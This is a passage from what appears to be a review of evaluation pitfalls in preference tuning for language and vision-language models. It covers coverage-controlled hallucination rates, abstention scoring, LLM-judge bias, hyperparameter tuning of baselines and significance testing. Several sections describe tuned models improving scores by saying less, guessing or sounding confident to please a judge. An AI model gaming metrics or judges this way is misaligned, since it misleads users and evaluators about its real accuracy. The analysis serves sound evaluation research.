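Lee raised the bias until the original model's coverage matched that of a tuned model, then compared their hallucination rates. To avoid fitting the bias to quirks of particular images, Lee chose it on half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, over several random splits. Three quantities describe the result:

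$$G_{\text{raw}} = H_0 - H_t, \qquad G_S = H_s - H_t, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{G_S}{G_{\text{raw}}}$$

Here $H_0$ is the original model's hallucination rate and $H_t$ is the tuned model's. $H_s$ is the original model's rate after early stopping lowers its coverage to match the tuned model's. The raw gain, $G_{\text{raw}}$, is the improvement a paper would normally report. The stopping-controlled gain, $G_S$, is the part of that gain that remains at equal coverage. The stopping share, $s$, is the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces without training.

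With RLAIF-V, the hallucination rate falls from 14.39% to 3.39%, a raw gain of 11.00 points. The original model's rate is 7.65% when it is stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage. The stopping-controlled gain is therefore 7.65 − 3.39 = 4.26 points, and the stopping share is 1 − 4.26 ÷ 11.00, or 61%.

| Model | Coverage | Raw gain (points) | Gain left at equal coverage (points) | Stopping share |
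|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 11.00 | 4.26 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 2.32 | −1.49 | Too uncertain to use |

Part of the gain is real for some of these models. The 95% intervals for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO exclude zero, and the two models kept gains of 4.99 and 4.61 points on 500 new photographs. CSR kept a gain of 2.46 points on those photographs, with an interval that also excludes zero, while HA-DPO had no measurable gain on either set. On AMBER, RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage. Early stopping reproduced 20% of RLAIF-V's gain there and all of CSR's.

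Controlling for coverage can also change which method looks best. The raw gains of RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO are too close to separate statistically. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V leads by 1.87 points, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

### Long descriptions with little in them

Comparing descriptions of equal length would have missed most of the effect of saying less here. RLAIF-V's descriptions average 93 words and the original model's 90, so matching length cuts nothing and attributes none of the gain to saying less. For the other three models, length matching reproduces between 14% and 24% of the gain. RLAIF-V writes about as much as the original model but covers fewer things, so Lee had to cut the original model's descriptions to about 52 words to match RLAIF-V's coverage.

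Repetition can also lower the score. In the earlier example of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car that is not in the image, mentioning the dog four more times would cut the rate from 25% to 12.5%, even though the false car would remain. In Lee's tests, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated an object already named in the same description.

Lee then reversed the bias to make the tuned models write more. With no more than 5% of descriptions hitting the length limit, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%. Almost all the added mentions were repeats. For example, one RLAIF-V description of a wedding had already mentioned the people and the cake, and the added sentence said the couple were enjoying their cake. Yet the original model's descriptions of the same photographs named about half the kinds of object the tuned models had missed.

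Tuning had therefore changed what these models mention, not just when they stop. The stopping share is a yardstick for the size of a gain, and Lee does not claim that early stopping caused the gain. Early stopping may also be too weak a baseline for judging the tuned models, because there are better ways to say less. When Lee asked the original model for a brief description, 11.5% of its object mentions were false, compared with 13.2% for early stopping at the same coverage. That difference was within the noise on CHAIR but not on AMBER.

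As a further test, Lee added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" wherever the tuned model's description left out an object that the original model had confidently named. On new photographs, this brought RLAIF-V's coverage to within a point of the original model's. With each kind of object counted once per description, 21.6% of the objects in RLAIF-V's descriptions were then false, compared with 26.9% for the original model and 8.4% for RLAIF-V before the additions. Restoring the coverage removed most of RLAIF-V's advantage, but about five points remained.

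The same caution appears on POPE. On the version with randomly chosen absent objects, RLAIF-V answered yes to 33.5% of questions, down from 40.6% before tuning, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. When Lee adjusted the original model's threshold so that it answered yes as often as RLAIF-V, the two had almost the same accuracy. Greater caution can therefore make a tuned model look much better on CHAIR and worse on POPE.

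Lee studied one original model with one prompt, but similar trade-offs appear elsewhere. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that reduce hallucination during generation, without preference tuning. Methods with higher coverage tended to have a larger share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. The correlation was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER, though over only a handful of methods.

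A model can make fewer false object mentions without describing less of the image. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied a variant of DPO for images to two models and tested them on AMBER. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of false object mentions fell from 7.4% to 4.4%, while its coverage, the share of objects in the image that it mentions, rose slightly from 51.8% to 52.4%, so saying less cannot explain the improvement. The small model Bunny went from 9.8% to 4.9%, but its coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. Saying less may explain some of Bunny's improvement, but measuring how much would require a comparison at equal coverage.

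### Declining to answer

With factual questions, the simplest way to make fewer errors is to answer fewer questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, fell from 75% to 26%. The share answered correctly also fell, from 24% to 22%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gives 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones, which most users would consider a good trade.

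In other cases, abstaining removes more correct answers than wrong ones. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information they needed for each TruthfulQA question, rate their confidence in it, and answer only if the average rating was at least 0.9. This is a prompting method, but abstentions affect the scores of preference-tuned models in the same way. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9% and correct answers fell from 86.9% to about 78.7%, so the models lost roughly two correct answers for every error they avoided.

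*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, argues that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, guessing earns $c$ points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is the better choice even at 1 in 365, the odds of guessing a stranger's birthday. Under this scoring, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini despite making nearly three times as many errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining.

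Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, the same weighting that AA-Omniscience uses. With a threshold of 0.75 it costs three points (the paper misprints this as two), and with 0.9 it costs nine.

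If each error subtracts one point, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4. A model that declined every question would score zero, higher than both. In Şenol's experiment, the cautious prompts raise the score only if each error subtracts more than about 1.95 points, equivalent to a threshold of roughly 0.66. Whether those prompts improved the models therefore depends on how much an error harms the user.

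Kalai and colleagues argue that no imperfect model is best for everyone unless the instructions state a confidence threshold for answering. A preference-tuning method that only makes a model decline more often changes the balance between errors and correct answers. To show progress, a paper needs to show that the model makes fewer errors for the same number of correct answers, or scores better at several stated thresholds.

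Later work on training models to abstain partly supports the argument. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, among several leading models, the more accurate ones were not generally better at judging when to answer, and that a model with 4 billion parameters could match leading models at this skill. This agrees with OpenAI's view that learning when to abstain can be easier than learning the facts.

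The proposed remedy has been harder to apply. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that most earlier training methods of this kind build in one fixed attitude to risk, so the model cannot adapt to a user who wants more or less caution. An earlier attempt to put the threshold in the prompt did not produce clearly different behaviour at different thresholds. Evidently, a model that is told the new scoring rule must also learn to act on it, and the 2026 paper proposes a training method for this.

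OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The scoring argument gives a good reason why developers might tolerate guessing, but not how much of a particular model's guessing comes from pressure to score well on benchmarks. The argument also fits short questions best. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones, so it is hard to score as right, wrong or declined.

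### Writing for the judge

Open-ended answers rarely have an answer key, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge. Besides accuracy, the judge's decision can reflect layout, tone and, as the Zephyr team conceded, length. Preference tuning may change a model's tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who label preference data often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this preference on to the model. LLM judges may also penalize admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that under the rubric of WildBench, a chat benchmark, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

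AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, with separate terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the prompt. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate as though both answers were equally long. Suppose the model contributes 0.2 to the sum inside the logistic function $\sigma$ and its answer's extra length contributes 0.5. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.7)$, about 67%, and the length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, about 55%.

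Length control can shrink a reported improvement without removing it. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with a new variant in a text-only experiment on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rates were 27.4% for DPO and 29.7% for the variant, a lead of 2.3 points. With length control, they were 24.1% and 25.9%, a lead of 1.8 points.

Length control leaves other biases in place, so the judge may still favor a confident tone or a neat list at any length. Length control also doesn't measure whether the statements are true, and Lee's results show that two descriptions of equal length can differ greatly in how much they cover.

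The problem gets worse when the same judge labels the training data and scores the finished model. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers and picks the more confident one 700 times. A model trained on those labels learns to sound confident. If the judge then compares it with an equally accurate but more hesitant baseline, the tuned model will win about 70% of the time. New test prompts don't help, because the judge's bias applies to any prompt. Zephyr came close to this setup, since GPT-4 rated its training answers and also judged the model on MT-Bench. A second judge helps only if it doesn't have the same bias. Ko and colleagues used two judges, the reward model ArmoRM for the labels and GPT-4o-mini for the test.

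The judge can be a scoring rule instead of a language model. CHAIR-DPO was trained with a reward based on CHAIR, so its CHAIR score partly shows how well it learned that rule. Its result on AMBER is better evidence, because AMBER uses different images and annotations. Its raw gain there was 4.39 points, of which 1.56 remained at equal coverage.

### Learning a preference without the image

The DPO loss falls as the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider margin, whatever the reason. In image preference data, both answers in a pair come with the same image and question. If the chosen answers are usually more cautious, or avoid objects that models often invent, the model can learn to favour them from the text alone.

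In 2024 Wang and colleagues removed every image from 10,000 preference pairs and trained Bunny on what was left. On MMHalBench, an image benchmark that GPT-4 scores from zero to six, the model did about as well as when it was trained with the images, or slightly better. Ordinary DPO, which used the images, had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the version without images had little improvement to match. The experiment shows that the images contributed almost nothing to this training run, but it doesn't prove that the tuned model ignores images when it answers.

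The mDPO method adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same, but one image is the original and the other is a crop with less visual information. Because the text is identical, the model can tell the two apart only by using the image. Ordinary DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answer, so mDPO adds a loss term that discourages this. With mDPO, Bunny's score rose to 2.96, and human experts rated its answers at least as good as those from ordinary DPO in 89% of cases.

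Lee examined the role of the image more directly. The original model's 500 descriptions contain 3,711 object mentions, of which 534 are false. For each mention, Lee measured how much tuning had changed the log-probability of the object's name. If tuning has taught the model to check the image, it should lower the log-probability of false names more than that of true ones. The model should also lose most of its ability to separate the two when given the wrong photograph.

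| Model | Extra reduction for false names, right image | Same, with another image |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Only RLAIF-V behaves like a model that has learned to check the image, and it also keeps the most gain at equal coverage. CHAIR-DPO distinguishes true from false object names just as well when given the wrong photograph, so it may have learned which objects models tend to invent in this kind of picture. That would reduce errors on MSCOCO photographs and could explain some of its remaining gain, but there is less reason to expect it to work on other kinds of image.

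Ko and colleagues looked for a similar problem in training data that includes a caption with each image. They measured the preference score, which is beta times the gap in the DPO loss, with and without the caption. The contextual preference gain is the score with the caption minus the score without it, so a gain of zero means the caption made no difference. They trained the small model Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO, SimPO and RDPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, and measured the gain on 2,000 training examples. It was close to zero for all three methods.

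Ko and colleagues call this context blindness, but it is weaker evidence about images than the name suggests. The image was in the prompt both times, so a model that reads it well may have little use for a caption, and a gain near zero could also be a good sign. However, they found that models with a higher gain tended to hallucinate less, which is evidence against that interpretation.

They also built a training method, C²-DPO, that rewards a larger contextual preference gain. On Object HalBench, a version of CHAIR with more varied prompts, 1.6% of responses contained a hallucinated object, down from 2.5% with an earlier method trained on the same data. They describe this as a 36% reduction, but on the 300 images that Wang and colleagues used for this benchmark, the difference would amount to about three responses. They also tested on AMBER, whose official scoring tool calculates coverage,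 but left coverage out of the results table. Readers therefore can't tell whether C²-DPO made the model better at describing images or led it to name fewer objects.

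## Was the baseline tuned as carefully as the new method, and is the gap larger than noise?

A results table compares trained models, but a paper's claim is about the methods that produced them. Even on a sound benchmark, a new method can score higher because its developers searched harder for good training settings, called hyperparameters, or because one training run happened to go well. Tuning hyperparameters means training with several values and keeping the best. For DPO, the most important hyperparameters are the learning rate and beta.

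### Better settings and lucky scores

Suppose a team tries nine settings for its own method and only one for the baseline. This favors the team's method in two ways. The team may find a setting that suits its method, while the baseline runs with one that doesn't suit it. The team also reports the highest of nine scores, which is usually high partly by luck, even if all nine settings are equally good.

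The advantage from luck alone is easy to calculate. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one run scores no higher than $v$. The best of $k$ independent runs scores no higher than $v$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(v)^k$. If the scores $V_1,\dots,V_k$ follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V_1,\dots,V_k)] = \mu + c_k\, s$$

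where $c_k$ depends only on the number of runs.

| Equally good runs | $c_k$ | Expected lead of the best over a single run, if $s$ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

If a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, its best of nine runs will score about 3 points higher than a single run on average, with no improvement to the method. If the baseline also gets nine runs, this advantage cancels on average, but one method will still lead by chance. The difference between the two best scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

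Choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes the luck that comes from the questions. Some luck from training remains, because a lucky run can produce a model that really is better. Anyone who deploys that model benefits, but the next team to use the method should expect an average run.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of selection for prompts instead of training settings. Two automatic tuners searched for good prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. When the winning prompt was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and tuner. In 67 of 176 cases, scoring this way also led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the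 default one.

These figures overstate how much luck contributed. The reference value is close to a plain average over all the candidate prompts (one that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%), so it leaves out most of the best prompt's real advantage. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten random splits. This lowered the reported scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of luck alone.

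### How much DPO depends on its settings

The other advantage, finding truly better settings, can be much larger. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen3 base models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the same SFT and then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. They trained each model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and tried extra settings at some sizes, for a total of 70 runs. They did another 27 runs on three Llama models, and 45 more that repeated the nine settings on the Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback as the preference data. Training and testing took 11,849 hours on H100 graphics processors.

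The team scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks with an LLM judge: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. The other seven are static tests, which need no judge. They cover science, mathematics, common sense and instruction following, and include TruthfulQA (MC2).

An Elo rating turns wins and losses into points, so that a lead of $D$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than whether DPO was used at all. The worst settings produced a model below the SFT model, so a new method could beat a DPO baseline that used them without improving on the SFT model.

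Each setting was trained only once, so luck has widened the gap somewhat, but it can't account for most of it. The 295 Elo points separate the best and worst settings in a block of 16. The best and worst of 16 equally good runs would lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, so luck alone would produce a gap this large only if the standard deviation between runs were more than 80 points.

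Many papers copy their DPO settings from earlier work. To test whether this is safe, Mahadik and colleagues measured each setting's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best setting in the comparison, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. Of the nine shared settings, the same one was best for the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models. But on the 4-billion model it had a regret of 0.997, almost as bad as the worst setting. Settings did not carry over reliably between model families either. When the nine settings were ranked for Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size, the correlation between the rankings was 0.67 for the smallest pair of models and −0.67 and −0.40 for the two larger pairs.

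Changing the preference data caused the same trouble, at least for the larger models:

| Qwen3 model | Best setting on Dolci (learning rate, beta) | Best setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
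| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Dataset size may partly explain this. UltraFeedback is smaller, so its runs had 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 for Dolci, and a higher learning rate may have made up for the shorter training. All the best settings were also at an edge of the grid in at least one respect, so better settings may exist outside it. The grid didn't include a beta of 0.1, the value used for Zephyr.

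Tuning would take less work if developers could choose settings well without running benchmarks, but validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training, was a poor guide. The setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.53 over all eleven benchmarks, about halfway between the best and the worst, and for the smallest model it was the worst setting on the chat benchmarks. One difficulty is that beta appears in the loss, so losses at different betas are not comparable. Ranking the learning rates separately at each beta did not solve the problem, since the ranking's correlation with the overall benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the size of the model.

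The ranking of settings also depended on the benchmark. Mahadik and colleagues calculated how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking. The average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.84 among the chat benchmarks, depending on the size of the model, and between −0.10 and 0.27 among the static tests, which included TruthfulQA. The best settings differed between the two groups. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the static tests combined and a tenth of that for the chat benchmarks.

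Static tests and chat benchmarks measure different skills, so some disagreement between them is natural and doesn't make the static tests invalid. Chat benchmarks can also agree with each other and still be wrong, since they may share a bias toward, for example, long answers. Using a second LLM judge changed the rankings little for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, where the two judges' rankings had correlations of at least 0.90. For the smallest model, the correlation was −0.27.

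In a paper on hallucination, a DPO baseline with settings chosen for AlpacaEval 2 may do badly on TruthfulQA even if DPO could do well with other settings. The comparison is fairer if the developers pick one setting for each method, use the same rule to pick them all, and state the rule. Tuning separately for each benchmark isn't a fair solution, because a deployed model has to use one setting for everything.

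### Studies that tuned every method

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly compare a new method at its best with a baseline at fixed default settings. They searched over settings for DPO, SimPO, and LN-DPO (a version of DPO that divides each change in log-probability by the length of the answer), all on Phi-3 Medium. They trained on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested on prompts from another, and used a reward model to judge the answers. The study took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

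The three methods' best average scores were within about 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. In direct comparisons, SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time. Even this small lead may come partly from more tuning attempts, because the search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's beta and margin but only five values of DPO's beta. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's, an advantage the scores don't reflect.

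The gap between the methods was larger when they weren't at their best settings. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when Ahrabian and colleagues compared the best run of each method, and 44.3% when they compared the 75th-percentile runs. On this model, SimPO's best result was hardly better than DPO's, and its main advantage was that a developer was more likely to find a good setting.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, saw similar behaviour in Mistral 7B. Of the betas they tried for DPO, only 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench, and some of the others produced models that scored below the SFT model, even though the training curves looked alike. But the Zephyr team had got one of its best-known results on the same benchmark from Mistral 7B with a beta of 0.1. The effect of beta evidently depends on the other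 settings, so a search over beta alone can miss DPO's best performance.

Some researchers who propose new methods do tune their baselines. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tested seven values of beta for DPO and twelve combinations of beta and margin for SimPO, all at one learning rate. It then tested the two best settings for each method at four more learning rates, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO.

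The best count of how often researchers skip this tuning comes from a neighbouring field, the study of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants, 54 of them from major conferences and journals. In 46 of the 64, the results came from a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the rank (the size of the added matrices) together.

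They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. At their best settings, all the methods performed within 1 to 2% of each other. On mathematics with a small Qwen3 model, for example, the best and worst of the ten were 0.84 points apart, averaged over three runs each. But the methods' best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, so a comparison at any single rate would have favoured some methods over others.

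*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how much a shared learning rate can distort a comparison. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for plain LoRA. Gains like this often disappeared after a full search over learning rates. The same could happen when a paper compares two preference-tuning losses at one learning rate, since they may need different ones.

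### Baselines scored below their true level

Faulty testing can also make a baseline look weaker than it is. Suppose a model solves 64 of 100 problems but writes 15 of the correct answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, so it scores 49. If training teaches it only to use the right format, its score rises to 64, and the results table shows a 15-point gain even though the model is no better at solving problems.

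Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, found signs of understated baseline scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model scored well below the figure reported by its developer or a standardized test. In several cases, the trained model also scored below that figure. The likely causes included unsuitable sampling temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are), short limits on answer length, and programs that failed to extract the answer from the text.

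*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 16.4 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8. The starting model scored about 49% in the paper but 64.3% in a standardized test. Measured from the higher score, the gain from format rewards shrinks to about 1 point and the gain from correct rewards to about 13.5.

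A commenter on the post at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that a better test might raise the trained model's score by the same 15 points, which would leave the reported gains intact. Testing both models again with the same set-up would show whether it does. The post's authors agreed, but replied that as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They also pointed to two other papers that had measured the starting model at about 64%. The commenter concluded that the papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their claims, not that the claims were false.

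The reduced gains above are closer to a worst case than to a corrected result, because they come from comparing scores on two different tests. These papers concern mathematics and reinforcement learning, but the same risk arises whenever a preference-tuning paper compares a chat-tuned model with a starting model that has had less exposure to the test's format.

### How large a gap must be

Even with careful tuning and scoring, the questions in a benchmark are only a sample of those that its authors could have written. A different sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary for this reason. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, it is

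$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/817}$, or 1.75 points. If two models with that score have independent results, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.75$, or 2.47 points. The difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.8 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level.

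But two models that answer the same questions don't have independent results. Most questions are easy or hard for both, especially if one model is a tuned version of the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 335 | 98 |
| **New model wrong** | 65 | 319 |

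The new model gets 433 questions right (53.0%) and the baseline gets 400 (49.0%), a difference of 4.0 points. By the unpaired calculation, this is within the noise. For the paired calculation, let $b$ be the 98 questions that only the new model gets right and $c$ the 65 that only the baseline gets right:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{817}\sqrt{163 - \frac{33^2}{817}} \approx 1.56 \text{ points}$$

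The difference must now exceed about 3.05 points, and it is 4.0. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the questions instead of 20%, the difference would need to exceed only about 2.2 points.

Readers can't do this calculation from a results table, because it needs the results for each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores. It also suggests sampling several answers to each question and averaging them, which removes some of the noise from the model's randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and adding averaging reduces it to 1 or 2.

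When a benchmark contains groups of related questions, the formulas above underestimate the error. For example, a model that misreads one of POPE's images may get several of the six questions about it wrong. When each group has $m$ questions and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With six questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so POPE's 3,000 questions carry as much information as 1,500 independent ones. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each image as a unit. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, cites evidence that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another analysis, which found that standard errors from typical evaluations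 are 40 to 60% too small.

### Seeds

A paired test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that the method would win again if the developers retrained both models. A different seed changes the order of the training examples, which can produce a noticeably different model. Test results also depend on a seed when the model picks its words at random.

The testing seed alone can change scores a great deal on a small benchmark. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They varied most on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. For several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the whole gain was within the range of chance variation in the model's scores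 before that training.

Other details of the test had effects of similar size. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten runs on tests this small. MT-Bench, with 80 questions, is closer in size to these tests than to TruthfulQA.

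A simple way to check whether a gap is larger than noise is to compare the baseline with itself. If two runs of the baseline differ by 3 points, a 3-point lead for the new method is weak evidence that the method is better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, in which both samples come from the same model and the true difference is zero.

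Repeating the training costs much more than repeating the test, so few papers include repeated training runs. Suppose the training seed gives scores a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method, the difference must exceed 5.5 points to be significant. With five runs per method, it must exceed about 2.5 points, or 2.9 if the developers have to estimate the standard deviation from those same ten runs. For a 1-point difference to be significant, each method would need about 31 runs. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with one seed, so their study can identify very bad settings but can't reliably separate two good ones.

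### Many comparisons at once

At the 5% significance level, a method with no real effect will still appear to have one in about 5% of comparisons, and papers usually make many comparisons. The SimPO paper tests four set-ups on three chat benchmarks, which makes 12 comparisons with DPO alone. If neither method were better and the 12 results were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%.

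The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, the p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The paired difference of 4.0 points in the TruthfulQA example above has a p-value of about 0.01, which is significant if TruthfulQA was the only test but not if it was one of 12.

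Bonferroni's rule is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as they do when one model is scored on three similar chat benchmarks. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Neither method can correct for comparisons that a paper leaves out. If developers tried 20 benchmarks and reported the five best, a reader who corrects for five will still be too lenient. Naming one main benchmark before training starts avoids most of the problem, because a single planned comparison needs no correction.

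Statistical correction also doesn't make up for a poorly tuned baseline. If DPO was run with a bad beta, its deficit may remain highly significant on every benchmark after any adjustment, because the two trained models really do differ. Error bars show only whether the gap is larger than noise, not whether the baseline was tuned well.

### The cost of tuning, and reporting a budget

Researchers who propose new methods can reasonably argue that full searches take a lot of compute. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, a DPO run on the 14-billion-parameter model took an average of about 165 GPU-hours. At that rate, running nine settings with five seeds each would take more than 7,000 GPU-hours for one method on one model, before any testing. Few university groups could get enough compute to do that for eight baselines.

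Partial runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. A developer could train nine settings for 30% of the way and finish only the best two, which would take about as much compute as four full runs instead of nine. The shortcut is least reliable for the largest model, where the correlation was 0.63.

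A second defence is that needing little tuning is a merit. Most users will try a few settings at most, so a method that works well at its defaults may serve them better than one that does slightly better when fully tuned. Ahrabian and colleagues argue that users need to know which method will do better for a fixed amount of tuning, which they can't learn by comparing only the best runs.

Several recent methods are promoted mainly as easy to tune. *SimPER* (2025) uses a loss with no hyperparameters and points out that KTO's loss has three. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's beta and margin, which it argues are hard to set, with one value that developers can calculate from the data. Liao and colleagues adjust SimPO's margin automatically for each preference pair.

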